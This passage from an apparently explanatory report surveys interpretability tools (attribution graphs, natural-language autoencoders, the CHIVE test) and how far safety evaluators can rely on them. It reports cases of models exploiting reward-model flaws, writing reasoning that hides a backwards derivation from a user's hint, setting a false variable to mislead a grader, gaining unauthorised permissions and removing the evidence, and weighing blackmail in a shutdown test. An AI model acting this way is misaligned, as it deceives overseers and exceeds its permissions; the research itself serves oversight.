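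With the attention patterns and a few scaling factors fixed, each feature has a simple linear effect on later features. If a source *s* has activation *a*ₛ and its connection to feature *t* has weight *w*, the arrow between them has strength *a*ₛ*w*. The total input to feature *t* is the sum of its incoming arrows:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Suppose "Texas" has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to "say Austin", so it contributes 2. "Say a capital" has an activation of 3 and a weight of 1, so it contributes 3. If an error node contributes another 1, the total is 6, and a sixth of the input to "say Austin" is unexplained.

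Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so the researchers prune it to the parts that most influence the output. The table shows the effect of pruning the graph for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the most important nodes the graph still accounts for.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
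|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

A person then labels the remaining features and groups those that do the same job. In another acronym prompt, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. The researchers grouped them because only the word's first letter mattered for that prompt. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method could produce all the groups they needed. The finished diagrams also leave out parts that seem obvious, such as features for "this is a maths problem", and Ameisen and colleagues didn't measure how much of the model's behaviour these simplified versions explain. An evaluator who sees one of these diagrams is therefore looking at a researcher's interpretation of the graph.

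### Two routes to Austin

In the Dallas example from the first section, the graph contains a route to "Austin" through "Texas" and a direct one. Because the graph describes the substitute model, Lindsey and colleagues had to check whether the original model also uses the route through "Texas". They chose their groups of features first, then suppressed one group at a time in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

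They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, which they had found by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer, which is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step. Some replacements had to be applied more strongly to work, particularly when the new place wasn't a US state.

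An evaluator might still want to know which route mattered more, and the strength of the arrows can be a poor guide. Lindsey and colleagues also graphed a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit mistakes in reward models for an auditing game. When asked for the best soup ingredient in one word, the model answered "Chocolate". The route through the features for reward models' mistakes was weak, and several routes that bypassed those features were stronger. Yet suppressing the features changed the answer to "vegetables", so someone who read only the strongest arrows would have missed a cause of the original answer.

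### A division that the text leaves out

Austin is the correct answer, and the model wrote no reasoning that might have misled anyone. The cosine problem from the first section is a better test. The full question was floor(5 cos(23423)), where "floor" means rounding down, and the model wrote 0.8 for the cosine to match the user's answer of 4.

In the model's written solution, 0.8 comes first and 4 follows from it. The graph for the digit 8 shows the opposite order. Features for the user's 4 and for dividing by 5 lead to a feature group labelled "4/5 → 0.8", which leads to "say 8". The model divided the user's answer by 5 to find the cosine it needed, a step that doesn't appear in the written solution.

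Lindsey and colleagues confirmed this by suppressing the groups of features in the original model. The model had given the digit 8 a probability of 67 per cent, but in each of five tests, 8 stopped being the most likely next digit. The test that suppressed the features for the user's 4 matters most here because it connects the supposed cosine to the hint. The researchers also tested changing the hint, but this requires only editing the prompt, so an evaluator who already suspected the hint wouldn't need the graph.

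A calculator would also expose the mistake in seconds, but the graph shows where the wrong number came from. The cosine is about 0.755, and five times that is about 3.78, which rounds down to 3. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the hint to 3, the model wrote 0.6 for the cosine and answered 3. Its reasoning was as bad as before, but its answer was now correct, so an evaluator who rejected every answer the model had worked out backwards would reject a correct one.

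Without a hint, the model gives the cosine as −0.8939 and answers −5. It writes that it used a calculator, but it had none. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of a real calculation in the graph, but they can't rule out that the graph missed one. Finding a division in a graph is therefore stronger evidence than finding no calculation.

A model can also misdescribe how it reached a correct answer. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude adds 36 and 59 by estimating the total along one route and working out the last digit along another. When asked how it got 95, it describes the school method of carrying the 1. Ameisen and colleagues checked the separate routes by suppressing the features for a number ending in 6. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. The model's explanation was inaccurate, but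 the method it described is valid and 95 is correct, so someone who only needs the total has no reason to reject the answer.

Some graphs don't settle how the model reached its answer. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' medical examples, a 45-year-old man has fatigue, mild breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model has to choose one more symptom for the doctor to ask about. It chooses chest pain and writes a sensible rationale about dangerous heart conditions. In the graph, the swelling and breathlessness feed into features for heart failure, as a doctor would expect. But the features for acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks, receive only weak input from the patient's symptoms. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis or had been influenced by the danger of a heart attack. A doctor would still have to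 judge the rationale on medical grounds.

### Missing causes

Fixing the attention patterns makes the arithmetic simple, but the graph then can't show why the model drew on one part of the text and not another. In the cosine problem, the graph shows what the model did with the user's hint of 4 but not why the model used it.

This is a particular problem for multiple-choice questions. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, and graphed its answer, "B". The main cause in the graph was a feature for text that follows "(b)". The graph doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year, because that happened through attention. With further investigation, the researchers found three features that were active on correct options and strongly affected the answer. The helium question in the first section has the same format, so a graph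 for it could leave out how the user's opinion led the model to choose B.

Error nodes cause a different kind of gap, because they have arrows going out but none coming in, and nobody can label them. In one test, a user scrambled the letters of a request for a program that searches for passwords, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had prompted the refusal. Unusual prompts will probably cause this problem because the substitute learned from ordinary text. Evaluators may be most interested in these prompts, since people who want to misuse a model have a reason to write strangely.

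Attribution graphs normally include only active features, so they can leave out an inactive feature that helps explain an answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and it named a famous one that he didn't write. Claude has features that make it decline to answer. These are active by default, but features for familiar names suppress them. Karpathy's name activated some of the familiar-name features, even though Claude couldn't name one of his papers. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. Someone using a graph to find the cause of the false answer normally wouldn't see the inactive features for declining. The researchers knew which features to look for because they had compared prompts about famous and unknown people.

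The arrows are only predictions about the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed one feature and measured the effect on another, the measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's predictions (1 would mean an identical ranking). The corrected copy's overall predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but much worse over many layers. The tests in the case studies were also fairly lenient, because the researchers usually suppressed several features at once, tried different ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect.

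### The cost of reading one graph

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. When a graph works, a trained reader can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours. Checking that understanding with interventions can take longer. According to Anthropic's summary, the work takes a few hours even for prompts of only tens of words, whereas modern models may write thousands of words of reasoning.

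The evaluator also has to choose which word to graph. In the cosine problem, the graph for the digit 8 was the revealing one. A graph for a word such as "Multiplying" might have shown only ordinary grammar. Graphing every word of a long solution would take far too long, so she needs some other reason to suspect a particular step.

As a rough calculation, suppose an evaluator judges 100 answers without graphs and gets 20 wrong. If graphs give insight on a quarter of prompts, including a quarter of the ones she misjudges, they could correct about 5 of her mistakes. Reading all 100 graphs would take 100 to 200 hours. In that time, a specialist who needs ten minutes per answer could check 600 to 1,200 answers directly. Graphs therefore make sense only for a few important cases, especially ones that no specialist can check.

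Even the 5-point gain assumes that she reads every useful graph correctly and that the others never mislead her, and the case studies can't test either assumption. Lindsey and colleagues built the tool, chose the prompts, labelled the features and wrote up the cases that had worked, which they say are a biased sample. The case studies show that a graph can contain useful information, but not how often it would improve someone's judgment, because they didn't compare people's verdicts with and without a graph.

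The researchers have some evidence that they weren't just seeing what they expected. They found that Claude sometimes plans a rhyme before starting a line, though they had guessed that it writes one word at a time and looks for a rhyme only at the end. For a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They report many other results that surprised them, but they hadn't formally recorded their predictions in advance.

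Circuit tracing also did not reliably help an AI agent in Zhong and colleagues' experiment with hidden rules. An agent may be worse at reading graphs than the people who designed them, but the result is a reason not to assume that success in a few chosen cases will carry over to other readers.

### Tools for other readers

People outside Anthropic can now make their own graphs. In May 2025, Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, a library that works with several popular open models, along with a website where users can explore the results, hosted by the interpretability platform Neuronpedia (Anthropic, 2025). The library computes the arrows, displays the graph and lets a user set features to new values to see how the output changes. An evaluator can use this last function to test an explanation, for instance by suppressing the feature that supposedly carries a user's hint and seeing whether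 the answer changes.

Even with the library, the graph is hard to read. Birardi and Paulo note in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* that graphs can contain thousands of nodes even for short prompts, and that automatic feature labels often aren't tested by intervention. They try to automate the interpretation by running additional prompts about the relevant concepts and comparing how the features respond. For the Dallas question, a prompt about Texas that doesn't mention Dallas could help distinguish a feature for the state from one for the city.

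An earlier account of the project, *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, expresses medium confidence in the method for short factual prompts on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, and low confidence for long written reasoning. The project had not yet tested its interpretations with interventions. Automation could save an evaluator hours, but she would depend on labels that nobody had read closely. A wrong label is harder to notice in a tidy summary than among the passages that activate a feature.

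### Classifying steps by the shape of the graph

A computer could also use graphs without interpreting them. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) proposes training a classifier to predict whether each step of written reasoning is correct from the structure of its graph. For step *i*, the software builds an attribution graph *G*ᵢ, converts it into a fixed-length list of numbers and passes the list to the classifier:

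$$x_i = \phi(G_i), \qquad \hat y_i = f_\theta(x_i)$$

The paper calls *x*ᵢ the step's "structural fingerprint". Such a list might include the number of active features or the share of influence that comes from error nodes. The hope is that correct and incorrect steps produce different patterns, even when nobody knows what the individual features mean.

This would save the evaluator hours of reading, but it would also remove most of what makes a graph an explanation. The evaluator would see only "step 4: probably incorrect", with the same uncertainty about false alarms as for a probe's score. The label would also be about whether the step is correct, not whether the text describes how the model reached it. One step in the cosine problem is incorrect and also misdescribes the model's computation, whereas "carry the 1" is a correct step that still misdescribes it.

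*LCoT-GV* (2026) also uses a graph to classify reasoning steps, but it builds the graph from the written text, without any internal evidence. Each step is a node, and a language classifier adds a positive link where earlier steps support a new one and a negative link where they contradict it. The cosine solution might get past a check for contradictions, because 0.8 times 5 is 4. A graph of the model's features could contain signs of the hidden division. Researchers should compare the two kinds of verifier on the same steps to find out whether those signs help in practice, since the text-based one doesn't need access to the model's activations.

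The term "attribution graph" doesn't always mean a graph of features. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, use it for a graph of influence among words. They object that many methods link each generated word directly to the prompt and ignore the generated words in between. A word-level graph of the cosine solution might show that the 8 in 0.8 depended on the user's 4, which could be enough to make an evaluator suspicious. It wouldn't identify the division, but she might find it easier to read because its nodes are words she can see and need no labels.

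### Features near the cutoff

An evaluator also has to know how much a graph's contents depend on choices made in building it. Many sparse autoencoders use a rule called TopK, which keeps the *k* highest positive feature scores and sets the rest to zero, so a feature that just misses the cutoff disappears completely.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, examined what this does to a graph's predictions. Suppose four features, A to D, have scores of 5, 3, 2.1 and 2.0, and the autoencoder keeps three. It keeps A, B and C. A researcher then removes a feature from the previous layer, and C's score falls by 0.2 to 1.9. C now drops out and D takes its place with a value of 2.0. But a standard graph contains only the features that were active at the start, so it predicts that C will fall slightly and has no prediction for D. Li measures the mistake as

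$$\text{error} = \frac{\lVert \widehat{\Delta z} - \Delta z \rVert}{\lVert \Delta z \rVert}$$

Here Δ*z* is the actual change in the features' values and the version with a hat is the predicted change. The error is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for a prediction of no change. In this example it is about 0.95, so the graph's prediction is hardly better than predicting no change.

Such swaps are common. Li tested five pairs of public autoencoders on small Pythia models. Some of the autoencoders kept only 16 of 32,768 features at each position. Removing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. When it did, the features that entered or left accounted for most of the change. Weakening a feature by a tenth instead of removing it changed the selection in only 19 to 25 per cent of cases.

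Li's alternative, the *margin graph*, applies the predicted change to every score and then selects the top features again. On one pair of autoencoders, this reduced the median error in predicting features from 0.739 to 0.121. But the standard graph was better at predicting how an intervention would affect the model's choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are". The features that enter and leave the selection add up to a larger change than the one in the model itself. The error of 0.739 therefore doesn't mean that standard graphs are equally bad at identifying what influenced an answer.

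The cutoff also affects whether two researchers would draw the same graph. Li trained autoencoders on the same model from different random starting points, then transferred a graph from one to another. Much of the graph was lost when the second autoencoder kept only its active features, and the lost part lay on features just below its cutoff. Two equally careful researchers could therefore show an evaluator noticeably different nodes for the same output.

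These results may not apply equally to Anthropic's graphs. Anthropic's transcoders, which Li didn't test, give each feature its own threshold instead of keeping a fixed number of features. A feature can still switch on suddenly when it crosses its threshold, so a similar problem is possible. In a pair of autoencoders that keep every positive score, where features fade in gradually from zero, the features whose scores crossed zero accounted for only 5 per cent of the change.

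With either kind of cutoff, a missing node is weak evidence that a concept played no part. If a graph for the helium question had no node for the user's opinion, the relevant feature might have fallen just short of the cutoff.

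## How far can safety assessments rely on internal readings?

AI companies often release a model with a *system card*, a report on what the model can do and how it behaved in safety tests. Anthropic's investigators used internal evidence in several of their cards in 2025 and 2026. Unlike those in an auditing game, these models had no planted fault against which the investigators could check their findings. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues note in *Would this change your answer?* (2026) that the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 cover questions with no available ground truth, such as whether a model represented a scenario as a test without writing that it did. The investigators mostly hedged about how much to trust the readings.

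### Readings about a model's motives

Several of the 2026 readings came from natural-language autoencoders (NLAs), the pairs of models that describe activations in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount a case from the card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model had to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true at the top of its script. The NLA described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, though the model's written output never mentioned one.

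Anyone who read the script could see the macro and the false variable. The NLA added a motive, which is harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did test a similar explanation by intervention, but on another model, Claude Opus 4.6, and in an artificial setting. They asked for a random odd number, while a line of code in the instructions offered a reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then took the NLA's description of one activation, changed "reward" to "penalty", and used the NLA to convert both versions of the text back into activations. They added the difference between these, Δ, to the model's own activation *h*:

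$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

Here α sets the strength of the change. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when the researchers added a random direction, so the state the NLA described probably influenced the answer. However, the preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt and didn't seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) add that the model may have reacted as if the prompt had said that even numbers were penalised. If so, it's still unclear whether the original state was a belief about rewards.

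Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, summarise a more serious case, in which an early version of Mythos Preview devised a way to gain permissions it didn't have, then removed the evidence. According to the NLA's descriptions, the clean-up was an attempt to avoid detection, and parts of the exploit were deliberately made to look innocent. Here too, the transcript shows the model's actions, and the reading concerns its reasons for them. Bazzani and Mossing mention no intervention that tested the reading.

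Investigators had better checks in two cases from their assessment of Opus 4.6. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the investigators had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the NLA's descriptions, it had computed 491 before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, because a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92". The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only when the model stated its answer. The investigators took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. Someone who saw only the word "deception" could have judged the model much more harshly.

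In the other case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. Before one Russian reply, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any. The user had mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced vodka with champagne. They suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language, and later found such data. This explanation is the best supported of the four because researchers can check the training data without trusting any reading of the model.

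### Awareness of being tested

A model that represents a scenario as a test might behave better in it than in real use. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and investigators check whether it blackmails him. In one run, Opus 4.6 chose not to, and it wrote nothing in its reasoning about suspecting a test. But an NLA description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

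Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the model as aware of being tested if a grading model found a reference to testing in at least one description. Anthropic reports that the model met this criterion in 16 per cent of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding, although it never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate was 26 per cent on a popular coding benchmark and under 1 per cent in ordinary conversations.

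These percentages depend on how many tokens the researchers read. If each description had an independent chance *f* of being flagged by mistake, the share of transcripts flagged by mistake would be

$$1 - (1-f)^{50}$$

With *f* at 0.1 per cent, that is 4.9 per cent of transcripts if 50 tokens are read and 39 per cent if 500 are. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their rule arbitrary and recommend using the rates only to compare one condition with another. The method can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, the model wrote down its suspicion in more transcripts than the method flagged, and even the descriptions of tokens next to a written suspicion didn't mention it. A card that reports no sign of awareness is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

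Because nobody can observe whether the model believed it was in a test, the researchers checked whether the rate changed as they expected. The rate was higher in most tests than in ordinary use. It rose when they added a direction for "this is a test" to the model's activations and fell when they subtracted that direction. When they made test prompts more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in all eleven tests they tried, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

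Šekrst and Geld object that an internal state representing artificial wording or a benchmark's format would have changed in the same way. The objection is strong against the comparison with ordinary use and the rewritten prompts, since both changed the wording. It is weaker against the added direction, which came from comparing a prompt that announced a test with a matched prompt that didn't. But that direction could still represent the topic of testing rather than a belief about the current conversation. Safety assessors also need to know whether the model would have blackmailed the engineer if it hadn't represented the scenario as a test, and they couldn't determine this just by measuring awareness more accurately.

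### Training a describer and a reconstructor

Both models in an NLA are modified copies of the model under study. Researchers insert an activation *h* into the prompt of the *describer*, in place of a word. Training adjusts both the describer and the *reconstructor*, which works from the description alone, to reduce the average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one:

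$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert h - R(D(h)) \big\rVert^2$$

*D* is the describer and *R* the reconstructor. Researchers usually report the result as the *fraction of variance explained*, which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation, *h̄*:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

If guessing the average gave an error of 10 and the reconstructor's error was 3, the FVE would be 0.7. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained for three Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

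This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The readable style comes from an earlier stage, in which another Claude model read snippets of text and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The describer first learned to imitate those guesses, and a penalty later kept it from drifting too far from them. In early experiments without this stage, some describers ended up writing garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. A fluent description is therefore not evidence that the NLA has described the activation correctly.

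Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation, not that it explains what the activation does. Suppose the describer produced "a yellow boat" whenever the model's input was about a grey horse. The reconstructor could learn this rule and rebuild the right activation every time, but the description would mislead human readers.

### Invented details

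NLA descriptions sometimes include invented details. As Opus 4.6 processed the first line of a couplet about a carrot, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, another description named a specific source that the passage hadn't mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more often correct than claims about details, and that claims repeated at several tokens were more likely to be true, so they read NLA descriptions for themes and look for repeated claims.

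These rules could be tested only on claims about the text, which anyone can check. Anthropic warns that NLAs may also invent things about a model's reasoning, where mistakes are harder to catch. The claim that Mythos Preview meant to mislead a grader is about the model's reasoning. Even if it was a general theme of the descriptions and appeared at many tokens, nobody has shown that these signs are as reliable for claims about motives as for claims about the text.

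*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used the reconstructor in place of a human reader to choose the better of two descriptions of an activation. The reconstructor chose correctly in all 320 comparisons where one description was of a different conversation, and 60.2 per cent of the time when the two differed in a single false claim. There were only 35 comparisons of the second kind, so the plausible range is about 47 to 73 per cent, and the reconstructor may have done no better than chance. A person might notice errors that the reconstructor misses, but can't compare a description with the activation, as the reconstructor could. Denamganaï also counted the autoencoder's own description as the true one, even though such descriptions can contain mistakes.

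Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed one claim at a time in descriptions from an NLA for a small open model, then measured how much worse the reconstruction became:

$$\Delta r(c) = r(z) - r(z_{\neg c})$$

Here *r* is the quality of the reconstruction, *z* the original description and *z*¬*c* the version with claim *c* changed. Of 1,517 specific claims, only about 2 per cent noticeably affected the reconstruction when changed. The test isn't very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher. But paraphrasing a whole description did little harm, while hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction, which suggests that the score depends mostly on the general subject.

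Dingeto also trained small NLAs on invented stories, where the truth of every claim was known. In all five standard runs, the NLA developed false wording that its reconstructor relied on, much like the yellow boat. A separately trained reconstructor relied on that wording much less. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such private codes in the NLAs for Claude, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction. Denamganaï found none in the NLA he tested. For now, ordinary made-up claims seem a bigger problem for evaluators than private codes.

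### An audit without the training data

An NLA can give an investigator a useful lead even if some of its details are wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a model from Anthropic's auditing game that exploits mistakes in reward models. An AI agent had to discover why the model behaved oddly. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Agents without one succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even when they had other tools for examining the model's internals. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found an NLA description that mentioned known biases of reward models.

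This is some of the best evidence that NLAs help investigators, because the agents couldn't find the answer by searching the training documents. Still, they failed in at least 85 per cent of attempts. The researchers had also added a grading rule that gave credit for evidence from inside the model, after deciding that the older rules undervalued it. The change may have been fair, but it favoured agents with an NLA. The results also depended on which layer the NLA read. An NLA that read a later layer often mentioned individual habits such as the chocolate but never the reward models behind them, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

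When agents could search only the early training data, which contained the documents about reward models, the NLA did not help them. They usually found the documents by searching for "reward model", and the NLA was nearly a distraction.

### Attempts to make descriptions more accurate

Bazzani and Mossing tried to improve NLAs for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They let the describer read many layers at once, along with a summary of earlier activations. In a short final stage of training, they used another model to reward descriptions for true claims about the text and penalise false ones. The share of correct claims rose substantially. When they applied the same rewards throughout training, the describer mostly learned to be vague. For example, it wrote about a "likely university setting" instead of naming the wrong university.

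The rewards depended only on claims that the judging model could check against the text or its likely continuations, so claims about the model's inner state were neither rewarded nor penalized. An evaluator who finds that every checkable statement is correct may start to trust the rest of the description more, even though the training did not directly reward accuracy there.

Bazzani and Mossing also built tests that resemble an investigator's work. In one, Qwen3-8B had to work out a writer's native language, the period of a book or the age of a blogger. It did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text, so the descriptions contained information that it couldn't otherwise report. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, read only the text and did far better than Qwen3-8B did with either. An investigator who has a stronger model might therefore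 learn little from the NLA.

Another test was to determine whether a misleading mark beside a wrong option, much like the user's opinion in the helium question, had caused the model's wrong answer. Performance improved during the first 100 rounds of training, but neither further training nor the new designs improved it after that. On two other tests, including one about how the model solved maths problems, longer training made the descriptions less useful to an investigator even though the reconstruction score kept improving. These measurements support Šekrst and Geld's argument.

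Dingeto's solution is to train the model under study so that chosen facts stay easy to read from its activations. A separate probe can then check an NLA's claims about those facts. On a small model, such a probe scored true claims above false ones 96 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent without the extra training. Developers would have to choose the facts in advance, so they couldn't use this method to check for a motive nobody has thought of.

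### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

If a reading explains why a model did something, it should help someone predict when the model would behave differently. Karvonen and colleagues turned this into a test with a system called CHIVE. An AI investigator looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, mostly to prompts from real chatbot conversations. It then edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

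For example, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain some code that contained this function:

$$\text{randomNum}(\text{max}, \text{min}) = \lfloor \text{random} \times \text{max} \rfloor + \text{min}$$

With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, as if the input named "max" were the highest possible result. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, which showed that the misleading names had caused it.

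The researchers made 1,294 claims about Gemma from such experiments, each that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. The edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points in the true claims and by 15 points or less in the false ones, though the investigator had thought the edits in the false claims promising enough to try. Another AI agent estimated the probability that each claim was true, using either the original transcript alone or the transcript and up to five calls to a tool that read Gemma's activations.

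The first tool was an NLA, and the second listed active features from a sparse autoencoder. Both could cover up to 32 tokens per call. The third was an *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about activations. The agents couldn't alter the prompt or the activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. The table shows how often each agent gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

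| Agent | Transcript alone (%) | With activation oracle (%) | With NLA (%) | With features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 80.8 | 81.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.9 | 81.0 | 81.2 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3 | 78.4 | 65.4 | 74.6 |

No tool improved any agent's predictions, and two tools made Gemini's predictions significantly worse. The result was the same with Qwen3-8B as the model under study. Allowing more tool calls and more tokens did not help, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the instructions for each tool.

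The tools affected the agents' verdicts. With the NLA, Opus 4.8 changed its verdict on 16 per cent of the true claims and 10 per cent of the false ones, usually towards "this edit will have no effect". Its accuracy rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false claims but fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true ones. A study that reported only how often the agent caught false claims would have made the NLA look successful.

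Karvonen and colleagues' explanation is that the readings usually mention both the cue in the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever mention that the cue caused the behaviour. The NLA's readings included this causal link for only 3 of 479 true claims. Vaguer clues appeared for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the agent could get from the transcript.

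Sometimes a clue helped. In a blog post that accompanies the paper and shares its title, Karvonen and colleagues report that the NLA described the function as probably "generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed the agent towards the misleading names. In another case, the NLA misled the agent. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the NLA, the agent had noticed where the name came from.

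The result seems to conflict with the successful audits of models with planted faults. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted fault often activates features unrelated to the conversation, such as a feature for reward models in a conversation about omelettes. An investigator can look for concepts that appear in the activations but not in the prompt. When the cause is an ordinary part of the prompt, such as the name of a function's input, the investigator would expect to find it in the activations anyway.

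### What CHIVE implies for system cards

This result may not apply directly to the cards. Most of the behaviours in CHIVE were simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a short story. A model that writes code to fool a grader may represent what it is doing more clearly. Investigators also tend to pursue cases where a reading is unusually specific or surprising, while CHIVE measured the average case. And the cards often include claims about what a model believed, such as that it "knew its cleanup code was concealing misbehavior", which could matter even if the belief didn't cause the behaviour.

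But many of those claims imply a cause. According to one card, a model had viewed its bypass of a permission system as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have stopped if it had represented the bypass as forbidden, and the tools failed to improve predictions of that kind. Readings taken after an action are a particular problem because a model can represent its past behaviour as deceptive without having intended to deceive. Simple behaviours with checkable causes should also be among the easier ones to explain, so failure on them gives little reason to expect success on harder ones.

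Most case studies in the cards also don't say what someone would have concluded from the transcript alone. Karvonen and colleagues tested something similar on four of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' cases, including the Russian replies and the rigged tool. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without revealing the cause and asked for five possible explanations. In every case, the explanation found with the NLA was among a model's first three in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the causes easier to guess. An investigator would also still have to work out which explanation was right. Even so, the results make these cases weaker evidence that investigators need an NLA to come up with an explanation.

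Karvonen and colleagues, some of whom helped develop NLAs, still consider the tools valuable because they provide evidence about internal states that no other method can. They recommend treating causal claims based on readings as suggestive until an intervention confirms them. By that standard, the explanation of the Russian replies is well supported, because investigators found the faulty training data. The claim about the macro needs more support. Investigators could tell the model that nobody will grade its script and see whether the false variable disappears, but the model may represent that statement as a sign of a test.

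## How do evaluators misread internal evidence?

Even with the intervention tests that Karvonen and colleagues recommend, evaluators can misread internal evidence. Suppose an evaluator judging the answer to the helium question sees an active feature labelled "user states an answer before asking". She concludes that the model copied the user and rejects the answer. The label could be wrong, or the feature could have had no effect on the answer. She might also have accepted the label too easily because she already suspected the model. She looked at the internals because she couldn't check the chemistry, so she would probably never discover a mistake.

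### Labels that fit only the strongest examples

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that the label people give a neuron can depend on which collection of text they use to find the passages that activate it most. In BERT, an early language model from Google, the questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences began with dates, and the top sentences from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who saw examples from only one of these collections would have given the neuron a sensible label that didn't fit the other two.

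Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained strongly activating sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons, 82 per cent of the sets for random directions in BERT's activation space, and 14 per cent of the sets of random sentences. A clear pattern is therefore poor evidence that a direction has a single meaning. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to have something in common for annotators to find. Evaluators go wrong when they assume that the same pattern holds for other text.

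Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measured how often labels fail. GPT-4 had written labels for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model, and each label had a score for how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activity. The researchers took 300 labels that scored at least 0.8 out of 1 and tested them on new sentences. If *E* is the set of test phrases that fit a label and *A* is the set that activate the neuron, then

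$$\text{precision} = \frac{|E \cap A|}{|E|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|E \cap A|}{|A|}$$

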